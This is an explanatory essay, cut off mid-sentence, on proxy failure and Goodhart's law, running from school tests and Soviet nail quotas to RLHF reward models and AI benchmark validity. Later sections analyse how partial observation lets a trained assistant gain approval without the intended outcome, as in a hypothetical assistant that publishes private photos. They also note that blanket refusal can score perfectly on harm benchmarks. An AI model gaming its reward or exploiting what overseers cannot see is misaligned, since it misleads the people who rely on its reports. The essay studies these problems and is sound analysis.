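# Proxy failure and Goodhart's law: what a measure leaves out, and how a score can be had without the thing it stands for

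## Measures used in place of what is wanted

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot easily measure, such as a test score for learning, a publication count for good science, or profit for value to customers. Proxy failure happens when the proxy rises but the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, an adage from economics usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Social scientists, biologists and AI researchers have described much the same problem, often under other names.

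School tests are the standard example. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate public programmes, thought achievement tests may well indicate general achievement when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. But once the scores are the goal of the teaching, he wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted as Campbell 2011), they "lose their value as indicators of educational status", and the teaching suffers too.

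His clearest case came from Texarkana, where outside contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons into schools for children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test score, and they were teaching the answers to particular items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that one test, and that they had done so. Most people found this scandalous. The contractors' defence amounts to denying that anyone had wanted something other than the score.

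The target, V, is what somebody wants, which in the contractors' case is that the children learn. The proxy, P, is the measurable quantity that stands in for it, here the score. (V and P also stand for the values of the target and the proxy, so one can write that P rose while V did not.) An attribute is one respect in which a situation can be better or worse, whether or not the proxy measures it. A pupil's attributes include her spelling, her long division, her curiosity and how much she will remember in a year's time, and a spelling test measures only the first. Optimisation pressure is how strongly anyone searches, selects or alters the options to raise the proxy. A contractor paid for every point applies a great deal of it, while a school that only looks at its scores once a year applies almost none.

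People measure a proxy instead of the target partly because they have to rank options, and ranking requires a single scale. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives this as the fundamental reason for proxies, which reduce a complicated situation to one number. Time and money are also limited. A journal editor would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but that information does not exist yet, and a standardised test can hold only so many items. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) adds that convenience is tempting. Counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs.

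Some targets are not just expensive to measure but impossible to write down. Manheim's list of what people want from education includes satisfaction with life, fitness for future jobs, intellectual curiosity and informed citizens. These take decades to show, they often conflict, and the people who set priorities seldom discuss them. A longer exam would not help much with these problems. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Braganza concludes that no decision-maker, whether human, animal or machine, can do without proxies altogether.

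### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper on monetary policy that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia names the paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The bank published it in 1976, in a collection drawn mostly from a July 1975 conference in Sydney, which is presumably why the remark is dated 1975.

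Suppose a central bank notices that the money stock and total spending have moved together for years, and starts restricting the money stock to restrain spending. Banks and borrowers adapt by moving some of the money into forms that the official statistic does not count, and the old relation weakens even if nobody cheats. Manheim reads Goodhart's remark as a point about inference, that a relation an economist learns under one set of rules breaks when the rules change. Goodhart does not seem to have intended to formulate a law. He told the interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

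Campbell was concerned with institutions and the people in them. He wrote that the more people rely on a numerical social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it will face, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these his pessimistic laws. The first is that the indicator loses accuracy, and the second is that people start to do the measured activity differently and worse. Goodhart claimed only that the regularity collapses.

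Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some of it came from studies of Soviet industry. Before planners set production goals, the total weight of a factory's products and the number of items were both useful summaries of its output. A nail factory would make its largest nails when weight became the official goal, and its smallest nails when the number of items became the goal.

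Campbell's comparison of vote counts and census figures in Chicago bears more directly on the claim that using a measure for decisions corrupts it. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people in the region suspected the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. The comparison covers only one city and relies on his own judgement of which figures deserved trust, but it does separate the effect of using a number from the effect of how carefully officials collect it.

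Campbell probably has priority. He presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, though this establishes his priority only if that version already contained the sentence stating the law. Jeff Rodamar has argued that formulations of the law go back to 1969. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law "arguably" came first and notes that none of these early statements was formal.

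Strathern's sentence comes from a 1997 paper on audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, records that she was writing about examination performance. She argued that the more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less anyone can learn from it about the individual student. She took the law from Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that, by Goodhart's law, every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

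Strathern's version is the easiest to remember and makes the strongest claim. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell a matter of degree, but Strathern wrote that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Taken literally, that goes beyond the evidence. Campbell's own paper described the American cost-of-living index as a regular part of political decisions yet relatively immune to distortion, which fits her claim poorly. When Goodhart (2006) returned to the law to ask whether it could explain the euro area's experience with inflation, he used his original wording.

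### Four mechanisms

None of the three sentences explains how a measure stops working. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the cases by mechanism. They imagine a regulator who wants V but can act only on P, and who therefore allows only those states of the world in which P reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is a simple way of raising the optimisation pressure. They distinguish four variants:

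- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the target plus some noise, so whoever selects for a high proxy selects for lucky noise as well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal.* Selection pushes into a region where the relation seen in ordinary cases no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows for, so its highest readings do not relate to storm damage as its lower ones did.
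- *Causal.* The regulator intervenes, and the intervention itself changes the relation. Someone uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, builds a great many in one area, and thereby alters the wind.
- *Adversarial.* Another agent with different goals causes the collapse. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it; French Hanoi had a similar experience with rat tails.

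These mechanisms differ considerably in how much harm they do. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but its simple form is mild. If the noise is normally distributed, a higher threshold still raises V on average, though by less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* gives the remedy as "just use Bayes", which means discounting a high score according to what is known about the noise. The extremal variant is harder to predict, because the relation can look sound over the whole observed range and then change sharply beyond it. Both variants can arise from selection alone, without anyone interfering with the system.

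The adversarial variant differs from the others more in its source than in its mechanism. An agent who wants a high score can exploit noise, push the measure into extreme ranges, or alter its causes. Manheim and Garrabrant say the variants also tend to occur together. Their categories help diagnose failures, but they don't provide a way to tell in advance whether a given proxy will fail.

### Policies, rewards and human feedback

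Anyone who trains an AI system has to start with a proxy, because training requires a number to improve. The University of Bonn interview describes an objective function, the formula an algorithm uses to score its options, as by definition a proxy for what people want the system to do.

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. For example, a chess program's policy assigns moves to positions, and a language model's policy assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. A reward is a number that grades what the agent did. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try things and adjusting its policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

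For some tasks a program can work out the reward, for instance by running a piece of code against a set of tests. No program can simply look up whether an explanation is clear or a piece of advice is sound. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way round this. People read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, until it gives higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

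chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73 per cent chance. The reward model then replaces the human judges. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They can also leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each request and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods optimise for the reward model's score.

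A reward model's score stands in for a judge's choice, which itself stands in for the quality of the answer. So a reward model could predict the judges' choices perfectly and still give a higher score to a wrong answer, if the judges had not noticed that it was wrong.

### Incomplete and still useful

Achievement tests already left things out under ordinary teaching, before anyone paid contractors by the point, and Campbell thought they could work well enough there. These gaps therefore cannot be the whole explanation of what happened in Texarkana. The contractors also had a reason to raise the scores and a way to do it without improving learning. A pupil who has seen the answers may get the same mark as one who has studied harder. Raising a proxy without the target is gaming, and raising it by way of the target is improvement.

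Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), a journal version of his earlier paper, treats the design of measures as two problems. One is to find measures that match the goal. The other, which he thinks people recognise less often, is to limit the perverse effects that undermine a measure or let people game the rewards. Solving one does not solve the other, since a test that is hard to cheat on may still be too narrow, and the questions on a broad test may have leaked.

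Even when pressure pulls a proxy away from its target, the damage varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, and they distinguish cases where over-optimising is merely useless from cases where it is harmful. Braganza argues in the Bonn interview that the pressure need not make a measure useless, because other forces can limit it. A firm whose internal indicators lead it to make unusable products, he says, will not survive in a competitive market. If every proxy is incomplete but only some fail, what else must be true of a proxy, and of the people or machines that pursue it, for it to fail?

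## What a measurement leaves out

Suppose a teacher sets ten questions worth one mark each and records only the total. A pupil who gets the first seven questions right and a pupil who gets the last seven right both get a recorded score of 7. There are 120 ways to get seven questions right, and all of them produce the same record. In mathematical terms, the total is a many-to-one map, a rule that gives every situation a value and may give many situations the same one. Practically every proxy is a many-to-one map.

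A fibre is the set of all situations that share a given proxy value. The 120 answer sheets with seven right answers form the fibre over 7, while the fibre over 10 contains a single sheet. The kernel consists of the differences that do not change the proxy's value. In its most general form, it is the relation that makes two situations equivalent if they score the same.

A proxy P can discard a lot of information and still be enough to work out V exactly. This is possible if and only if V is constant on every fibre of P, meaning that any two cases with the same value of P also have the same value of V.

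To prove this, suppose first that some rule g turns the proxy into the target, so that V = g(P). Two situations in the same fibre have the same P, so they have the same g(P) and therefore the same V. Conversely, suppose V is constant on every fibre, and let g(p) be the value V takes on the fibre over p. There is only one such value, so this defines a rule, and V = g(P).

The proof does not require the rule to be increasing. A proxy that always fell when the target rose would lose no information about the target, but maximising that proxy would drive the target as low as possible.

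The teacher can see from the total how many of her ten questions each pupil can answer. But if she wants to know who can do fractions, and the last three questions are the ones about fractions, she can't work it out from a score of 7, because the pupils with that score include some who got all three right and some who got none.

### Losses that matter and losses that don't

The kernel is easier to describe when the proxy P is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of attributes. If s is a situation and d is a change to it, then P(s + d) = P(s) + P(d), so the score stays the same exactly when P(d) = 0, whatever the starting point. The kernel is then the set of changes d for which P(d) = 0, and the same changes describe every fibre.

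Take a farmer with three fields that yield x, y and z tonnes of wheat. He wants to know the whole harvest, V = x + y + z, but he weighs only what comes from the first two fields, P = x + y. A change (a, b, c) leaves P alone when a + b = 0, which means it has the form

(a, −a, c) = a(1, −1, 0) + c(0, 0, 1).

Two directions therefore span the kernel. The first, (1, −1, 0), moves a tonne from the second field to the first and changes V by 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The second, (0, 0, 1), adds a tonne in the third field and changes V by 1. If the yields change from (3, 1, 2) to (4, 0, 2), the proxy P stays at 4 and the harvest V stays at 6. If they change from (3, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 0), P is still 4 but V falls to 4. From P alone, the farmer can't work out how the yield is split between the first two fields or how much the third produced. Of these, only the third field's yield matters to him.

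The size of the kernel turns out to be a poor guide to the damage. A single linear score over 100 attributes has a kernel with 99 independent directions. If the target is also linear, and isn't just a multiple of the score, one can always choose those directions so that 98 of them leave the target unmoved and only one moves it. That one direction is enough to make the target unreadable from the score. (Whether anybody can actually push the world along it is a further question.)

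A proxy that covers every attribute can still leave out something important. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways in which a proxy can be simpler than the value behind it. It may cover only some of the attributes, as the farmer's scales do. It may cover all of them more crudely, as when the true value is 2x + y and someone who doesn't know the weights uses x + y. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1 then raises the true value by 1 but leaves the score unchanged, even though the proxy includes both attributes. Or the proxy may measure something else entirely, which people use because it tends to correlate with what they want.

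Whether lost information matters depends on the target as well as the proxy. Lee, Tiňo and Styles (2026), in *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data*, describe one hospital that takes blood and runs scans at the same time, and another that does them one after the other, in either order equally often. Each hospital keeps an event log, which lists the steps of a patient's treatment as a sequence. The log has to list even simultaneous steps in some order, and if each order is equally likely, the two hospitals' logs are statistically identical. This doesn't matter to a manager who wants to know the total staff time, which is the same in both hospitals, but one who wants to know how many staff the hospital needs at once can't find out from the log, however many patients it covers. Recording when each step starts and ends would let the manager work this out.

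### How correlation hides the kernel

A small example with yes-or-no attributes shows why people might be slow to notice these losses, even when the losses are serious.

Suppose a flat is fit to live in only if it has safe wiring, a watertight roof, working heating and clean water. An inspector checks the wiring and the roof and awards a point for each that passes. Each of the four attributes can be good or bad, so there are 16 combinations. Four of them score a perfect 2, because the inspector doesn't check the heating or the water, but only one of those four is fit to live in.

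How much a perfect score means depends on how the flats got into their current condition. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, one in four of the flats with a perfect score is fit.

Now suppose that most landlords either look after everything or neglect everything. In 90 per cent of flats the four attributes are all present or all absent, with equal probability, and in the remaining 10 per cent they are random as before. The chance of a perfect score is 0.45 + 0.10 × 1/4 = 0.475. The chance that all four attributes are present is 0.45 + 0.10 × 1/16 = 0.45625. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.96, so 96 per cent of flats with a perfect score are now fit.

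Finally, suppose a landlord starts with a flat that has none of the four and fixes the wiring and the roof because the inspector checks those. The flat then scores 2 without ever having been fit to live in.

| How the flats come about | Perfect score | All four attributes hold | Fit, given a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Attributes move together 90% of the time | 47.5% | 45.6% | 96% |
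| Landlord supplies only the two reported attributes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The inspection and its fibres are the same in all three rows. Only the mix of flats within the top fibre changes. To validate the method in the second row, an inspector might pick 20 flats with perfect scores and examine them thoroughly. There is a 45 per cent chance that all 20 would be fit. If they were, he would reasonably conclude that wiring and roof are a good guide to whether a flat is fit, but they are a good guide because of the landlords' habits.

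The guide can stop working even if nobody tries to cheat. If a well-meaning council in the second row repaired the wiring and roof of every flat, all of them would score 2, and 47.5 per cent would be fit, up slightly from 45.6 per cent. But a perfect score would no longer make it nearly certain that a flat was fit, because more than half the flats with that score would be unfit.

### No reworking of the score brings it back

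Information theory gives a way to put a number on what is missing. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has one bit, and a certainty has none. The uncertainty about the target that remains once the score is known is

H(V|P) = Σ Pr(P = p) × H(V | P = p),

an average over the possible scores p, in which each score counts according to how often it occurs. It is zero exactly when V is constant on every fibre, leaving aside situations that never occur.

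An inspector who sees a score of 0 or 1 knows the flat is unfit, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from perfect scores. When the 16 combinations are equally likely, H(V|P) is about 0.20 bits, compared with 0.34 bits before the inspection, so 60 per cent of the uncertainty remains. When the attributes mostly move together, only about 11 per cent remains.

H(V|P) depends on the population as well as the measure, so it can mislead. If every landlord in a city fixes only the wiring and the roof, H(V|P) is zero, because anyone who knows what the landlords are doing can be certain that every flat is unfit. A tenant who still relies on last year's figure of 96 per cent is confident and wrong, and H(V|P) doesn't measure that kind of error.

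People often respond to a disappointing score by processing it further. They turn it into a percentile, fit a curve to it or build a league table. The data-processing inequality sets a limit on this. If Z is any quantity that someone computes from P alone, then

H(V|Z) ≥ H(V|P).

This is because someone who knows P learns nothing more about V from Z, so H(V|P) = H(V|P, Z), and knowing both P and Z can't leave more uncertainty on average than knowing Z alone. In terms of fibres, two situations with the same P must also have the same Z, so the new calculation can merge fibres but can never split one. Reworking a score may make it easier to read, which can be worthwhile, but recovering what the score lost requires information from somewhere else. A second measurement helps to the extent that its kernel differs from the first one's, since the pair misses only what both of them miss. The farmer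 needs to weigh the third field, because more decimal places on the first two won't help him. The same limit applies to a reward model, whose kernel includes whatever the human judges failed to notice.

Lee and colleagues show how quickly such losses build up in ordinary software. Commercial tools for analysing event logs usually start by counting, in a table, how often each activity directly follows each other one. With five activities that each occur once, the frequencies of the possible orderings have 120 independent components, and the table keeps 20. Any later calculation on the table, such as ignoring rare transitions, can't recover what was lost and may lose more. Lee and colleagues point out that when a tool reports from such a table that two steps ran at the same time, the conclusion comes from the tool's own rule and nothing in the table confirms it. They also simulated a group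 of hospitals of four types. A representation that kept track of which steps ran in parallel recovered all four types perfectly, scoring 1.000 on an index of agreement, while the best method that used the flattened sequences scored 0.633. They built the differences into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often real hospitals differ in this way.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before language models existed, because they test for things like intelligence and anxiety that nobody can observe directly. They call what a test is meant to measure its construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores support claims about that construct. The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to construct validity. They are construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance,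 where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct.

The inspector's two-point check is a case of underrepresentation, while a maths exam in difficult English is a case of irrelevant variance, Messick's second threat, because its marks depend partly on reading. Irrelevant variance also loses information, even though the score responds to too much, because the result is still a mixed fibre. If the mark is mathematical skill plus reading skill, a good mathematician who reads poorly can get the same mark as a mediocre one who reads well, and nobody can tell them apart by the mark.

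Both threats are common in benchmarks, the sets of tasks with scoring rules that developers use to compare AI systems. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

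Some of Bean and colleagues' examples fit Messick's categories closely. A benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, a mathematics competition without calculators, has numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it won't predict how a model handles larger numbers, which is an example of underrepresentation. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, so a model can lose marks for bad formatting even when its reasoning was fine. Bean and colleagues think GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, is a generally valid test of school maths, but they are more doubtful about using it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original ones were in their training data.

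The percentages are rough, because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review looked at how researchers designed and justified their benchmarks, and a badly justified benchmark may still work.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the scores with a method that Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959. If tests measure what their makers intend, two tests of the same trait should agree more than two tests of different traits, even if the tests of different traits share a method. The 48 usable benchmarks often did not meet this standard. Benchmarks that shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, tended to rank models similarly. Sharing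 a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing the concept that the benchmarks were supposed to measure.

Their clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

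Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for "reasoning" and "knowledge" rank models in much the same order. The benchmarks may measure the same ability, or the abilities may be distinct but developers who improve one tend to improve the other. Desai and colleagues say they did not separate out general ability, so their correlations don't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, a model trained in an unusual way could do well on one kind of task and badly on the other, and the high correlation among existing models would not have predicted this.

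On a benchmark of harmful requests, a model that declines everything gets the same full marks as one that declines them with good judgement. Researchers noticed this and introduced separate benchmarks for over-refusal, which distinguish the two. Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do worse on the other.

### Losing context on purpose

In *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that many of these losses are deliberate rather than mistakes in test design, because an institution has to remove context before strangers can use what it knows.

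Nguyen gives every student essay two evaluations. One is several paragraphs of comments, and the other is a letter grade. In the comments he can draw on months of conversation, and can judge a future journalist on her prose and a nursing student on how she applies an ethical theory. A dean can average grades across a whole university, and an employer who has never met Nguyen can read them, but neither could do much with thousands of comments. Grades can be used this widely because they leave out everything that requires a shared background to understand.

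A "hide" was the amount of land that would support an average family. To assess one, a person had to know the soil, the fish in the river and what happened in a drought. Distant officials couldn't check any of that, so as government became more centralised, societies tended to switch to acres. An acre of marsh and an acre of good soil are equal in the new measure, though they counted very differently in the old one.

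Someone also decides which differences a measure records in detail and which it groups together. Nguyen takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's history of classification. The international system for recording causes of death had separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the countryside, it had one category for cliffs and one for everything else. An official who wanted to prevent deaths on farms could not use these categories to distinguish a fall from a haystack from a fall from a tree.

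Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, objects that the trade-off exists only if "data" means something aggregated over many people and contexts, and that someone who looks at one person in one context gets the nuance back. This seems right, but most of Nguyen's argument still holds, because his essay is about data as large institutions collect it. Measuring one person also leaves things out. A man who weighs himself every morning can't tell from the scales whether he has lost fat or muscle.

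### When people adopt the measure as the goal

An incomplete measure does less harm while the people who use it remember what it leaves out. They still care about what it omits, so they can notice when the score no longer tracks the target. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how they stop caring. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still unformed values enters a setting that offers a simplified, often numerical version of them, and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it.

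Nguyen opens with a story about a couple who went on a long European holiday with friends and wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's total. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided walking mattered more than friendship, because the step count was just clearer than the value of the opera or a dinner with friends.

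Nobody in that story cheats or stands to win a prize. Governments can also fixate on a score without being rewarded for it, to judge by the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report on how crude the ranking was. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen follows, governments largely ignored the report and came to care intensely about their rank, even though no concrete benefit depended on it.

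Law schools illustrate both value capture and an ordinary response to incentives. After US News and World Report began ranking them, schools that had pursued different missions, such as serving poor communities, found that these missions lowered their rank, and they lost donations and applicants as a result. Administrators could follow the ranking without believing in it. Many prospective students, however, seem to have stopped asking what kind of lawyer they wanted to become and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

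A subtler version, which Nguyen calls application capture, doesn't change the values people profess. An academic may sincerely say she cares about understanding but judge every paper she writes by its citations.

Using a proxy is not value capture as long as the person stays in charge of it. Someone can try to raise her step count for three months, ask whether she feels any healthier, and stop using the Fitbit if she doesn't. Nguyen also accepts that people may choose capture for good reasons, since a clear score can motivate them to exercise when a vague wish to be healthy can't. He sees this as a trade in which people gain motivation and easy comparison but give up values that fit their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy climbing when he looked for elegant climbs instead, whereas someone fully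 captured by the scale would have kept trying to move up it.

Nguyen's evidence is mostly stories and other people's fieldwork. Accounting researchers have run experiments on a similar effect they call surrogation, the tendency of managers to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy. A manager who should be making customers happy, for instance, comes to think of the survey score as their happiness. In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects this. Managers showed the tendency, and paying them by the measure made it stronger. The increase was smaller when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategy.

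These managers still tended to maximise the measure when Choi and colleagues removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure meant giving up other earnings. Money therefore can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that people replace a hard question with an easier one that comes readily to mind, and don't notice themselves doing it.

Later work from the same field suggests that surrogation doesn't depend on pay. In an experiment reported in *Surrogation*, a paper on measurement and cognitive effort, the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that phrases naming measures produce brain activity more like that for concrete words, and phrases naming strategies more like that for abstract ones. That fits the idea that measures are easier to think with,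 though a brain scan can't show that this drives a manager's choices. Choi, Hecht and Tayler reported in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers who had helped select a strategy were less prone to surrogation, but that merely discussing the strategy didn't have the same effect.

### Would it help to keep everything?

A measure has to leave things out to be useful for ranking. A full description of every flat in a city would not tell a tenant which one to rent. Nguyen makes a similar point about his own comments on student essays, which in bulk are "bordering on unusable" for an administrator. He doesn't want institutions to give up data. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a largely sympathetic response in the same magazine, adds that some sorting of people into categories is necessary.

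Neth argues that the reply leads to a dilemma. A description of value broad enough to cover everything that matters could be accurate, but nobody can write it down and make decisions with it. A narrow description is usable but will leave out things people care about. Neth sees this as a problem for decision theory as a whole, which recommends maximising a utility function without supplying one that is both usable and accurate.

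The constant-on-fibres result partly weakens this point, because it does not require a measure to keep everything. The target is itself a many-to-one map. Many different flats are equally fit to live in, and an ideal inspection would give them all the same score, but it must not give that score to an unfit flat. For event logs, Lee and colleagues recommend first settling what decision the comparison is for, then choosing the least detailed record that still separates the cases the decision depends on, and only then collecting data.

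Their advice works best when there is one decision and somebody can state it in advance. A letter grade goes to a law school, an employer and a dean, who want to know different things about the same student, so one of them may need information that the grade leaves out, even if another doesn't. For the vaguest targets, such as whether a pupil has become more curious, nobody can check whether the target is the same for all pupils with the same score, because nobody has a second way of measuring it.

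## Why more feedback from the same view does not recover what is missing

Neither reworking a score nor collecting more scores from the same view can bring back what the measurement lost. If a developer trains a reward model on human comparisons, collecting another ten thousand can reduce noise, because the mistakes of a judge who is sometimes careless tend to average out. But more comparisons don't help distinguish two different outcomes that look the same to the judge every time.

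Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out how much unlimited feedback can reveal in this situation. Their agent passes through a sequence of states, such as the states of a computer while the agent installs software. Each state has a reward, and the return G of a sequence is the sum of its rewards:

G(s₀, s₁, …, s_T) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^T R(s_T)

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The map Γ (capital gamma) turns a table of rewards R into the returns G = ΓR. The target here is the return, which the learning algorithm has to infer from the judge's choices.

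If the judge sees everything and the learner knows how consistent her choices are, enough comparisons determine every return up to an additive constant, as Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023. The chance that she prefers one sequence to another depends on the difference between their returns, by the same formula as for reward models, so the learner can work out the difference from how often she chooses each one. The constant doesn't matter, because adding ten points to every option doesn't change which is best.

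### What a judge's choices can reveal

Now suppose the judge sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and has to guess what happened. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to the sequence s after seeing o. The belief matrix B collects these probabilities, with one row for each observation and one column for each sequence, and every row adds up to 1. She compares observations by their expected return,

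(BG)(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where the sum runs over all the sequences.

Her choices depend on G only through BG. If someone changed the returns by an amount in the kernel of B, meaning a G′ with BG′ = 0, she would make exactly the same choices. (The farmer's kernel contained changes to the harvest. This one contains changes to how much each outcome is worth.)

Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as the true one if and only if

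G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is a constant and im Γ is the set of return functions that some table of rewards can produce. They call ker B ∩ im Γ the ambiguity.

If two return functions G̃ and G produce the same choice probabilities, they give the same differences in expected return, so BG̃ and BG differ by a constant c. Each row of B adds up to 1, so Bc = c and B(G̃ − G − c) = 0. This means G̃ − G − c is in the kernel of B. It is also in im Γ, because rewards can produce G̃, G and any constant. The converse follows by reversing these steps.

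Suppose a photographer asks an AI assistant to back up her pictures. The assistant can copy them to her own disk or to a public website. Either way, she sees only a message that the backup is complete, and she considers the two outcomes equally likely. If the backup fails, she sees an error message, and that outcome is worth 0 to her.

If she doesn't mind where the pictures go, the two outcomes might be worth (5, 5). If she cares about privacy, they might be worth (12, −2). The message has the same expected value in both cases, since ½ × 5 + ½ × 5 = 5 and ½ × 12 + ½ × (−2) = 5. Either way, she prefers it to the error message about 99.3 per cent of the time, so a million comparisons would only estimate that percentage more precisely, without showing which pair is right.

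Her row of the belief matrix is (½, ½), so the kernel consists of all multiples of (1, −1). The two pairs of values differ by (7, −7), which is in the kernel. Since each outcome has its own final state, suitable rewards can produce any pair of values, so the ambiguity is the whole kernel. The pair (−2, 12) also fits her choices. An assistant trained on that pair would always publish her pictures, and if the true values were (12, −2), she would lose 14 points each time compared with a private copy.

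Suppose she also judges some runs where she can see that the pictures went to her own disk. This adds the row (1, 0) to the matrix. The kernel is now trivial, because only (0, 0) satisfies both a + b = 0 and a = 0. If her comparisons show that a private copy is worth 12, a public one must be worth 2 × 5 − 12 = −2, even though she has never knowingly judged one.

Lang and colleagues show more generally that if every sequence produces one fixed observation and at least two sequences look alike, B always has a non-trivial kernel, because it has fewer rows than columns. They also show that the judge's choices still determine the returns up to a constant if the observations are just randomly distorted versions of the sequences, the distortion preserves enough information, and the judge updates her beliefs correctly without ruling anything out in advance.

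### Ambiguity that makes no difference

Some differences that feedback can't settle don't matter. Suppose a courier earns 10 points when she delivers a parcel. Under another scheme, she earns 4 points when she picks it up and 6 when she delivers it, but loses 4 if she brings it back. If every job ends in a delivery or a return, both schemes give a total of 10 points for a delivery and 0 for a return. A judge's comparisons of whole jobs couldn't be used to tell the schemes apart, but this wouldn't matter because the best way to do the job is the same under both.

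This is an example of potential shaping, which moves reward between the steps of a task according to a number assigned to each state, called the potential. Under the usual technical assumptions, it changes every return by the same constant. The rewards are therefore only partially identifiable even when the judge sees everything, but the returns and the best policies are still identifiable. The photographer's case is different because the uncertainty is about the returns, so different candidate values can imply opposite actions.

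### Treating the judge's view as complete

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback makes no allowance for what the judge couldn't see. If a judge approves of a log, the learning algorithm credits whatever actually happened. When each sequence produces one fixed observation, unlimited feedback leads it to the apparent return,

G_obs(s) = (BG)(o), where o is what the judge sees when s happens.

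The apparent return is the same for all sequences that produce the same observations. Training then favours the policies with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, which may not be the ones with the highest average true return, J.

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a policy can go wrong. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Write E⁺ and E⁻ for the averages of these errors under a policy. Compared with some reference policy, a policy shows

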